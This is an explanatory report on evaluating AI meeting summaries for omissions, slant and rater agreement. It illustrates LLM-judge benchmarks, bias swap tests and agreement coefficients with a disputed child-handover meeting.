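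One weakness of the comparison is that the added and altered notes all came from an earlier round of work, while most of the omissions were new. The gap grew slightly when the researchers looked only at the new omissions. A more serious weakness is that no independent clinician has confirmed that the missing facts belonged in the notes. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge notices a fact missing from the transcript's summary, which is not quite the same as noticing a bad note.

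### Remedies that did not work

Asking the judge about completeness, asking it for a score, and combining eight of its answers each helped a little when it had both notes to compare. When it saw only one note, these changes mostly made it stricter or more lenient with clean and incomplete notes alike.

Changing the judge's instructions helped slightly more. The researchers' company uses a judge whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The judge did not flag more clean notes as a result, but it still flagged 12.1% of them, too many for routine use.

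The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 others. Anyone tuning a judge on a few dozen notes could be misled in the same way and should set some aside for a final test.

Giving one judge more room to reason raised its score for detecting omissions on those 47 consultations from 0.57 to 0.67. But it also improved detection of additions and alterations, so the gap between omissions and those other errors did not close.

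### Listing the facts first

The remedy that worked best was to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the summary. A question like "Does the summary mention that Luis denied drinking?" gives the model something specific to search for, unlike "Is anything missing?"

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach to measure omissions in medical summaries. It lists the facts in a consultation, finds those missing from the summary and weights each by its effect on the list of possible diagnoses. A critical fact counts as 1, an important one as 0.5 and any other as 0.1. In one example, a patient with fatigue has low haemoglobin, which scores 1, and recently visited Vermont, which scores 0.1. The trip would matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

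MED-OMIT also raises the weight of a fact that is the only evidence for or against a diagnosis. If several facts point to the same underlying problem, they split one point equally, but a fact that stands alone gets the whole point. The system then uses whichever weight is higher. This suits disputes well. Luis's denial is the only statement in the meeting against the claim that he still drinks, so it would get full weight even if a rater thought it minor.

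Three doctors reviewed 330 of the system's facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time about its importance. They saw some of the system's answers before giving their own, which may have raised these figures.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the approach. The first, which they call the pipeline, has four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
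2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other version is a single prompt that GEPA wrote. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts, check each one and then give a score. The prompt did badly at first because the judge had almost no room to write out the list. Once the judge had room, it gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority result.

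| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The single prompt and the pipeline are both much better than the eight simple judges, but they still miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more of them than the pipeline does, at a tenth of the cost. The pipeline's output is more useful for a disputed meeting, though, because a reader can check "Luis's denial is missing" in seconds but would have to reread the whole transcript to check a score of 9.

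The pipeline and the method that built the benchmark both begin by listing facts from the transcript, so the pipeline might do well only because it repeats the same choices. But a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts told the pairs apart about as well, which suggests that listing facts does help. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, a doctor who did not know which was which sided with the pipeline every time. However, the doctor was one of the researchers, and ten notes are very few.

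The list alone helped only a little. When the researchers gave it to a judge that still returned one overall score, the judge improved from 0.57 to 0.63, while the pipeline's separate verdicts reached 0.79 on the same notes.

Averaging those verdicts hides a single serious gap, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and incomplete notes contained 92.9%. In one test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%. Both methods flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

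An evaluator can't use either version with its published settings on a new product. The researchers tried both on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which a panel had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many small things, so there is more to flag. After the researchers reset its threshold on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. An evaluator should expect to reset the threshold on local notes too.

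The evaluator also needs a separate check for commission errors, because a summary could include every listed fact and still contain an invented claim, such as that Luis had moved in with his sister.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions failed when the main statement of a fact was missing but a full restatement remained elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

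This may not be an omission, since the information is still there. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a reader would find it only by reading the whole note. In 37 of the 61, though, it was in the assessment and plan, which many readers do look at.

Where a reply appears hardly matters in the handover summary, which is only four sentences long. It matters more in a ten-page assessment. If the section on parental alcohol use gives only Dana's allegation, and Luis's denial appears six pages later under "Next steps", a busy reader may never see the denial. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this. For contested points, an evaluator can apply a simpler rule by hand, which is that the reply should be in the same section as the allegation.

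Omissions are also harder to detect when a fragment of the original remains. The single prompt caught 53.3% of complete removals but only 27.9% of partial ones. "He finds the handovers too much" is a fragment of what Luis said, so the most serious omission in the example is a kind that the detectors often miss.

### Who decides what matters

A good summary leaves out most of a conversation, so a list of missing facts measures quality only after someone has decided which facts the summary needed.

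One way to find omissions is to see what several people include when they summarise the same material. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for this in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). Annotators divide several human summaries into points no longer than a clause and weight each point by the number of summaries that contain it. In the paper's example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that point has a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, so that point has a weight of 3.

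To score a new summary, the evaluator adds up the weights of its points (*D*) and divides by the highest total that the same number of points could have reached (*Max*):

*P* = *D* ÷ *Max*

A point that none of the human summaries contains has a weight of zero but still counts towards the number of points. A summary therefore loses marks for including less important points, not for being short. Different summaries can also score equally well. If two points have the top weight and four have the next, there are six equally good ways to choose four points. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown give this variation in what people include as the reason for the method in their later, longer article, *The Pyramid Method*.

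The method needs at least five human summaries to give stable scores. With only one human summary, a score could change by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote that summary. Five people would have to watch or read every meeting in the test, which is expensive.

The deeper problem for disputes is that the weights measure what people usually write down. If four of five hurried social workers leave out Luis's denial, it gets a weight of 1, and an AI summary's score drops very little for leaving it out too. The Pyramid method is useful for learning what a profession considers routine, but it should not set the weight of a contested point.

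A written severity rubric tells graders how to judge the importance of a fact. Fox and colleagues found that models need one. Without a rubric, two generations of the same model family graded 171 details and reached an agreement coefficient of only 0.177. Of the 52 details that one model called supporting, the other called 37 critical. With a rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662 on 683 details.

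The increase can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the researchers also changed the models and the set of details. On a harder comparison that was closer to the original one, agreement with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

Under the rubric, a fact is critical if an error about it in the note would plausibly lead a competent clinician to do something different, or would remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. A fact that isn't critical is supporting if the error would materially weaken the record. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one.

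Agreement does not show that the grades are right. The rubric also made one model family grade more severely, raising the share of details it called critical from 51% to 64%. An independent clinician gave the same grade as the rubric-guided models on 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three. But the doctor on the research team, reviewing ten facts that had triggered the pipeline, called only one critical at first and six after considering more context.

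Readers from different professions may also want different things. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, asked 18 physicians and 13 psychologists in Norway to use an AI scribe for four weeks and then rate one of its notes. The two groups gave almost identical overall ratings and differed significantly only on whether the note was succinct, which the physicians rated 4.7 out of 5 and the psychologists 3.7.

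Engan and colleagues suggest that psychologists may care more about narrative detail that short notes lose. That is possible, but a low rating for "succinct" would more naturally mean that the notes were too long. The result could also easily be chance, since the group was small, each person rated a different note, and this was one of eight qualities compared. The written comments are more informative. One clinician complained that the scribe filtered out talk of upbringing and conflicts, while another was glad that it left out small talk. A scribe can satisfy both only if it distinguishes the two kinds of talk, which matters in a family dispute because the conflict is the reason for the meeting.

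### Scoring the handover summary

For the handover meeting, the evaluator can adapt the medical rubric to a social work manager's needs. A fact gets 3 points if leaving it out could put someone at risk, 2 if it relates to a disputed matter that could affect decisions about the boy, and 1 if it only makes the record more complete. This gives eight facts worth 14 points in total.

The table also shows how three other readers might set the weights. A fact counts as kept if its content is in the summary, even without the speaker's name, because the earlier check for commission errors already records missing attributions.

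| Fact | Kept? | Manager | Dana's lawyer | Luis's lawyer | Booking clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana says it was an hour | Yes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Luis says it was ten minutes | No | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Luis says he apologised | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dana disputes the apology | No | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Luis says he can't do "all of it" | No | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dana alleges that he drinks | Yes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
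| Luis denies it | No | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The worker will ring on Thursday | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Points kept** | 4 of 8 facts | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
| **Score** | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The summary scores 0.43 with the manager's weights and from 0.36 to 1.00 with the others. If a council required at least 0.5, the summary would pass with the weights from Dana's lawyer and fail with those from Luis's lawyer. The clerk's score of 1.00 is reasonable for a clerk, but it would be badly misleading in a report on whether the notes are safe for child protection.

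The score also depends on how omissions are counted. MED-OMIT treats a fact as missing if any part of it is missing. If the evaluator applied that rule to the speakers' names, only the phone call would count as kept, and the summary would score 1 out of 14. The Pyramid formula, with the manager's weights, gives a higher score. The summary's five claims earn 6 points in total, with none for the claim about handovers. The best five facts would earn 11, so the score is 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. None of these scores is wrong, but they can't be compared, and a vendor who reports one should say how it was calculated.

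An evaluator can limit the influence of whoever sets the weights by giving both sides of a contested point the same weight, as the manager did. This follows from the rule that a summary including one side must include the other. The handover summary keeps one side of each of its three disputes, so it gets half the points for them whatever the weights are. Its total can then exceed 0.5 only if the phone call has a greater weight than "all of it", and few people responsible for the family would accept that.

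The earlier checks are still needed alongside the score. The version made entirely of accurate quotations attributes every claim correctly, but it keeps the same four facts, so it also gets 6 out of 14. A summary that gave both accounts of each dispute, quoted "all of it" and mentioned the Thursday call would get all 14.

Someone with no stake in the dispute should set the weights before seeing any summary. The result should list the missing facts, since a manager can do more with "'all of it' is missing" than with a score of 0.43. A summary can have a high average and still omit an important fact, so any summary that lacks a 3-point fact should fail regardless of its total.

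## Measuring slant towards one speaker or one reading

A summary can pass every check so far and still favour one parent. Suppose the handover note read: "Dana explained that Luis had left the boy for an hour. Luis claimed it was ten minutes." A claim checker would pass both sentences because each account is attributed to the right parent, and an omission checker would pass the note because it includes both accounts. But "explained" presents Dana's hour as fact, while "claimed" casts doubt on Luis's ten minutes.

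To measure slant, an evaluator needs something to compare the summary with, and that should be the conversation itself, not an ideal of balance. Dana makes most of the accusations at this meeting, and a summary that shows her doing so isn't slanted. Slant is the difference between how a person comes across in the source record and how the same person comes across in the summary. It can arise in four ways:

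| Source of slant | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Dana's hour survives and Luis's ten minutes do not | Share of each speaker's contested statements in the summary |
| Wording | Dana "explained", Luis "claimed" | Count of the reporting verbs used for each speaker |
| Emotional tone | "Luis became defensive" | Readers' impressions of each speaker |
| Certainty | "Luis thought it was about ten minutes" | Each speaker's certainty in the transcript and in the summary |

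Luis didn't hedge, so the last example weakens his account while appearing to report it. The same four measures apply to slant towards one reading of an ambiguous remark. "He finds the handovers too much" gives the milder reading of "all of it" as certain, though nobody at the meeting was certain of it.

### Benchmarks for framing

Researchers usually study slant under the name of framing, which means presenting the same facts so that one interpretation stands out. Pastorino and Moosavi's "Frame In, Frame Out" is the first large-scale benchmark of framing in AI-written news summaries. Its 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles were generated by 27 systems, all now old. Three OpenAI models classified each summary by vote as "framed" or not, based on features such as emphasis, evaluative wording or blame. Experts also labelled 320 of the summaries, and their agreement coefficient with the models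 was 0.62.

The researchers used expert labels to correct the models' votes. Experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had flagged and 16.3% of those they had passed, so each flagged summary counts as 0.778 of a framed summary and each passed one as 0.163. After correction, many of the larger systems used framing more often than the BBC's own human-written one-sentence summaries. The BBC summaries had framing rates of 31% for health and science and about 53% for politics, so a target of zero would be unrealistic.

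The correction uses the same two values for every system, so no system can score below 16.3%, and a system will look better than it is if the models tend to miss its framing. A more serious limitation for disputes is that the label shows that a summary contains an interpretation, but not whom the interpretation favours or whether the article already contained it.

Comparing the summary with its source solves part of this problem. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. For the reviews, the summary's label differed from the source's in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, the range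 was 21.9% to 26.2%. Most of these changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions, and fewer than 1% of summaries switched between positive and negative.

These models are small or old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The measure would also miss most slant in a dispute, because it gives the whole conversation one label. The handover meeting is negative from start to finish, and a summary that blamed only Luis or only Dana would be negative too.

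Automatic measures of slant can mislead. An earlier study, *P3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), used a classifier to label news articles and their summaries as left, centre or right, and found that more than half of the machine-written summaries had a different label from the article. But so did more than half of the human-written reference summaries. In the BBC dataset, 37.8% of the reference summaries had apparently moved from left to right. BBC journalists are unlikely to have changed the slant of their own articles so much, so the classifier probably labels single sentences poorly. An evaluator should test any slant detector on careful human summaries before trusting its results on machine-written ones.

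### Care records that differ only by sex

The clearest evidence of slant in public services comes from English care records. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's sex changed. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were new in 2024, and the other two dated from 2019.

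Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes in sentiment, topics or word choice. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men and 8% more about mental health. It also chose different words:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
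| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Complex" usually described a man's medical history, while the matching woman just had "a medical history". "Despite" came from sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. "Text" appeared because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") but a man's by describing the man.

In one pair of summaries, Mr Smith went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while Mrs Smith had "subsequent health complications". A claim checker would pass both. Rickman searched all the summaries for diagnoses not in the records and found only 18, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out or softened.

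The study also shows that sentiment scores can mislead. Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than those of men, which was a sign of harm, because playing down an illness makes a note sound cheerful. Rickman considered three sentiment tools but dropped one because it scored the original records differently when only the sex was changed. The other two barely correlated (0.09). Word counts and matched pairs of sentences were much more informative.

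Rickman did not test whether staff who read Gemma's summaries would give women less care, though it seems likely that some would. The study also left out records that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the person's sex would not produce a comparable situation. This was reasonable, but slant between two people could matter most in those records.

Slant can also affect how a summary presents someone's character. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) tested how three small open models summarised 154 Americans' accounts of their lives. Two of the models kept closer to the meaning of white men's accounts than to those of some other groups, and the third strayed furthest from Black men's. Differences between the stories themselves may explain some of the gap. A second test avoided that problem by adding the speaker's race and sex to the instructions, which made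 all three models less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values.

Psychology researchers who read some of the interviews in full complained most often that the summaries dropped or glossed over painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. In another summary, a man's whole life had revolved around addiction, although he had described early success at school and the family troubles that came before it. The models also tended to make the stories more positive than the speakers had. A summariser with this tendency would probably soften "I can't do this any more".

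### Coverage by speaker

The simplest test of slant counts whose statements survive:

1. Before seeing the summary, list each speaker's side of every dispute in the transcript.
2. Mark each statement that a reader could recover from the summary.
3. Divide the number that survive by the number listed, separately for each speaker.
4. Subtract one speaker's share from the other's.

| Dispute | Dana's side | Kept? | Luis's side | Kept? |
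|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wait | An hour | Yes | Ten minutes | No |
| The apology | He said "fine, sorry" | No | He said sorry | Yes |
| Drinking | He gets like this when he drinks | Yes | No drink since March | No |
| **Coverage** | | **2 of 3** | | **1 of 3** |

The table leaves out "All of it" because Dana didn't dispute it. The gap is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33 in Dana's favour. With the manager's weights from the omissions check, Dana keeps 4 of 5 points and Luis 1 of 5, so the gap grows to 0.60. The weighted figure is more useful because the apology matters less than the other two disputes.

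Neither figure shows that the product is biased towards mothers, or towards whoever speaks first. A summary that keeps one side of each of three disputes has to split them at least 2 to 1, so even choosing sides by coin toss would always produce a gap this large. To find a pattern, the evaluator needs to average the gap over many meetings in two ways. The average of the signed gaps shows whether the product tends to favour one kind of speaker. Averaging their sizes, ignoring the sign, shows how lopsided a typical summary is. If a product favours the mother by 0.33 in half its notes and the father by 0.33 in the rest, the first average is zero even though every note is slanted, and the second is 0.33.

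Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, automated this kind of test for 50 debates in the European Parliament. A language model saw only the summary and tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said. Software then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

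The comparison has to be made speaker by speaker because a score for the whole summary can miss reversed opinions. In the researchers' toy debate about buying doughnuts, reversing two speakers' opinions lowered a standard similarity score for the whole summary only from 0.79 to 0.72, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. Scored speaker by speaker, the reversed version dropped to 0.50, but the paraphrase still got only 0.56. A low score should therefore prompt someone to read the summary, not count as proof of slant.

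Most of the five models covered some parts of a debate better than others. Two Claude models favoured early speakers. Two small open models favoured the last speakers and ignored many of those in the middle, and GPT-5 showed a much weaker pattern. Left-of-centre parties also fared better, mainly because the summaries included more of what their members said. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced the bias towards speakers at certain points in the debate, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not.

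*MODS* (2025) takes a similar approach to collections of documents, querying each source separately so that none dominates. This suits prepared speeches but could distort a summary of an argument. Luis's "Ten minutes" can't be understood without the accusation it answers, so a system that summarised his turns separately might drop it as a fragment.

Public consultations raise the same problem with hundreds of speakers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on Americans' written opinions about public questions. A small model trained on people's ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. For two of the questions, the researchers asked 1,000 people per question whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model's summaries scored lower on representing the opinions of people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on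 tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002.

A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. But it is a difference between average scores, so it doesn't show how many minority views the summaries included. The definition of a minority also matters, because the opinions that software picked out as unusual overlapped by less than 10% with those of people who felt outnumbered, though both groups of opinions scored lower. Before looking at any summary of a case conference with six professionals and one father, an evaluator should name the people whose views it must include.

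### Swapping names or sexes

Coverage shows whose points the summary underrepresents, and a swap test can show whether that person's name or sex is the reason. The evaluator changes only that detail in the transcript, has the product summarise both versions several times, and compares the results. The test works for police report drafts as well as meeting summaries.

The swap is difficult to get right. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses fixed rules that exchange words such as "he" and "she". The rules don't change names, and they swap every such word regardless of whom it refers to, so they would turn the boy in "You left him on the step" into a girl. A language model can handle this better but may make other changes. Rickman used one and then discarded any pair whose versions differed in sentence or word counts, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman".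 A person should also read both versions of a short transcript.

The evaluator needs to change the two parties to a dispute separately. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They wrote four versions of each account, one for each combination of the writer's sex and the other person's, and asked four models for a verdict.

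Changing a person's sex altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes were noise, because the models sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. But noise should favour men and women equally, and 64% to 73% of the changes favoured women. Making the writer a woman cut the odds that the writer was blamed by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The models were judging one-sided accounts, so a summariser may behave differently. Changing each person's sex separately is still the right design to copy, because an evaluator who changed only Luis's sex would miss any effect of Dana's.

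For the handover meeting, the four versions have a mother accusing a father, a father accusing a mother, a mother accusing another mother, and a father accusing another father. If the summaries omit "ten minutes" equally often in all four, the cause is probably the phrase's position or brevity, but if they omit it mostly when a father says it, the product is biased against fathers.

Names can have an effect of their own. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of AI triage in emergency departments, changes a patient's sex and first name together, then changes each alone. It also leaves out cases such as pregnancy, where changing the patient's sex would make no medical sense.

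Finally, the evaluator must know how much the summaries vary when nothing has changed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of AI-simulated survey answers, found that repeat runs alone produced a small apparent effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Suppose Luis's reply is kept in 9 of 20 summaries, and the same reply from a woman is kept in 15 of 20. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if sex made no difference, so the evaluator should repeat the test on many meetings before accusing the product of bias.

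### Asking readers of the summary alone

Neither test measures the overall impression a summary leaves. To measure it, the evaluator gives one group of readers only the summary and another group the source record, and asks both groups the same questions about each party. The second group should have the audio if possible, since people who read a transcript judge a speaker's manner differently from people who listen. No one should be in both groups, because a reader who knows about Luis's denial can't forget it.

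| Question | What the meeting supports | Likely answer from the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the boy wait? | The parents disagree | An hour |
| Does Luis drink now? | Dana implies it and he denies it | Yes |
| Which parent is more reliable? | Can't tell | Dana |
| Should someone check that Luis is safe? | Yes | No particular reason to |

Every question needs "can't tell" as an option. The measure of slant is the difference between the answers of people who read the summary and those of people who heard the meeting. If 70% of readers think Luis drinks now, compared with 30% of listeners, the summary has shifted the impression by 40 percentage points. Both groups bring their own prejudices, but the comparison removes most of the effect of the prejudices they share.

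Subbiah and colleagues asked three psychology researchers to rate, "based on the summary alone", how competent each of eight interviewees seemed on a four-point scale. With one model's summaries, ratings averaged 3.67 for white interviewees and 2.79 for Black interviewees, while another model's summaries produced almost no difference. The sample was tiny, and the raters had already read the interviews, so they could not really judge from the summary alone. Using raters who had not read the interviews would make this a much better test.

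### Whether to keep charged language

All these tests assume that a summary should leave the same impression as the conversation, which some organisations might not want. "You left him on the step" is an accusation, and a council could reasonably want calm language in its files. Loaded words influence readers, and a parent shouldn't gain an advantage by choosing the harshest ones. But Dana's anger is part of what happened at the meeting, and Liu, Feng and their co-authors argued in 2023 that a summary should preserve the source author's perspective instead of neutralising it.

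Neutral wording can remove information about how a source portrays someone. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) had GPT-4o write two kinds of summary about a person or organisation in each of a set of news articles. One prompt asked for "a factual and neutral tone", and the other told the model to mirror the article's language and bias. GPT-4o then judged whether the article cast that person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. It was right 69% of the time from the neutral summaries, 95% from the mirroring summaries and 93% from the full articles.

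Neutral wording clearly lost information. But the second prompt also asked for explicit and strongly reflected framing, so those summaries may have exaggerated it. An article also usually has one point of view to preserve, whereas Dana and Luis have two, so a model told to mirror the bias of their meeting would have to choose between them.

| Approach | Sentence about the step |
|---|---|
| Neutralise | The parents discussed a delay at a handover. |
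| Adopt one speaker's framing | Luis left the child on the step for an hour. |
| Quote both speakers | Dana told Luis, "You left him on the step for an hour"; he answered, "Ten minutes." |

The third approach is best for contested points. The summariser uses neutral words and puts any charged words in quotation marks with the speaker's name. The first sentence sounds fair but obscures the accusation, much as "health complications" obscured a woman's delirium.

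Some products are also meant to describe the speakers. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system that interviews one party before a mediation and writes a one-page report for the human mediator. The system is instructed to describe the person's negotiation style, how they express frustration and how much they trust the process. It estimated students' preferences better than human mediators did in a simulated dispute between housemates, but mediators have not yet evaluated its reports.

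A description such as "Luis is defensive and distrusts the process" may help a mediator prepare for a session. In a record that a court might read, it would be a commission error, because nobody said it, and it would affect how readers interpret everything else Luis said. If a mediator needs the description, the product should put it in a separate document with the quotations it relies on, so that the mediator can disagree with it.

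### Equal space and unequal support

Giving both parents the same amount of space can also be unfair. Suppose Dana had shown the worker timed photographs of the boy on the step, and Luis had answered only "Ten minutes." A summary with 30 words for each would have to pad his reply or cut her evidence. Coverage by speaker avoids this because it measures the share of each parent's points that the summary keeps. If Dana makes six points about the wait and Luis makes one, a summary that keeps all seven covers both parents fully, even though she gets far more words.

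Evidence raised at the meeting belongs in the summary, with the name of the person who offered it, while evidence from elsewhere, such as footage from a neighbour's doorbell camera, belongs in the worker's assessment. A summariser that gave Luis's account less space because of the footage would be deciding the dispute, and the reader could not tell.

The number of supporters each view has is harder to handle. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) say in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that summarising systems tend to smooth over disagreement and favour the majority. Their system, tested on film reviews, extracts each critic's opinions, then calculates the overall position that disagrees least with all the critics together. A language model only puts the result into words. With this method, weaker models handled disagreement about as well as stronger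 ones.

Deciding what to include before writing is useful for disputes too, but the method's calculation doesn't suit them. Dana implies that Luis drinks now and Luis denies it, so "yes" and "no" each disagree with one person. The method settles ties by averaging, which would give something like "Luis may drink", a claim neither parent made. If three relatives sided with Dana, "yes" would disagree with one person and "no" with four, so the summary would leave out Luis's denial.

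A compromise between differing views may help someone choose a film, but a social worker needs to know who said what. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should represent minority views faithfully even when it draws out the majority's position. A summary of a family dispute can show how opinion was divided by reporting that four people believed Luis was drinking, as long as it also reports that he denied it.

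## Using human raters and their disagreement

Most of the checks described so far need a person to make judgments, such as whether "for an hour" needs an attribution, whether Luis's denial matters, or whether an LLM judge was right to flag a sentence. Another person with the same transcript may decide differently. An evaluator therefore needs at least two raters who work separately, a measure of how far they agree, and a plan for the sentences they disagree on.

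### Measuring agreement

Suppose raters A and B each pass or fail 100 summary sentences:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 88 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.90. Chance could account for most of this, because each of them passes 93 sentences, and two people who each passed 93 at random would agree on about 87.

An agreement coefficient corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

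coefficient = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Jacob Cohen's kappa (1960) and Kilem Gwet's AC1 (2008) both use this formula, but they estimate chance differently. For kappa, chance is the agreement two raters would reach if they guessed on every sentence, each at their own pass rate:

- *p*ₑ = (0.93 × 0.93) + (0.07 × 0.07) = 0.87
- kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

AC1 rests on the assumption that raters guess only on sentences they find hard, and that a lopsided split means few sentences are hard. With two labels, *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of sentences passed:

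- *p*ₑ = 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13
- AC1 = (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 0.89

So the same 100 sentences show either poor agreement or excellent agreement, depending on the coefficient. Two other patterns with ten disagreements help to explain why:

| Pattern | Both pass | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Raw | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
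| Failures are common | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B passes everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Kappa drops when failures are rare, even if the raters make no more mistakes. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. AC1 avoids that problem but has a worse one for this purpose, because it is as high in the last row, where rater B never marks a sentence as a failure, as it is in the first.

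*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with LLM judges. Clinicians find five unsafe notes among 100. One judge misses all five, and another catches all five but also flags five safe notes. Each judge agrees with the clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second, while AC1 is 0.95 for the first and 0.94 for the second, so the judge that catches no unsafe notes scores slightly higher on AC1.

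Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead, with α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were randomly shuffled. For the first table, α = 1 − 0.100 ÷ 0.131 = 0.24, close to kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it allows for any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and scales on which a 2 is closer to a 3 than to a 5. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used it for AI-written medical answers, many of which had two or more annotators. The annotators were medical professionals, students and AI researchers, and their agreement was low both for whole answers and for separate sections.

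An evaluator should report the four counts first, because a reader can calculate every coefficient from them but not the reverse. The evaluator should then report agreement on failures, which is twice the number of sentences both raters failed, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. In the example this is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, compared with 0.95 for passes. If A fails a sentence, there is only a 29% chance that B fails it too, which matters to anyone relying on these raters to find errors.

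*CARE* (2026), a study of error flags in medical summaries, reports this measure as F1. Two clinicians scored 0.85 on omissions from summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 on omissions from summaries of the ACI-Bench consultations. Pairs of clinicians scored between 0.44 and 0.80 on unsupported sentences, which were rare.

Kappa or alpha should follow, with a confidence interval. In the example, only 12 sentences received a fail from at least one rater, so the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.6. Reporting AC1 as well does no harm, but a vendor who reports only AC1 leaves out the information a buyer most needs.

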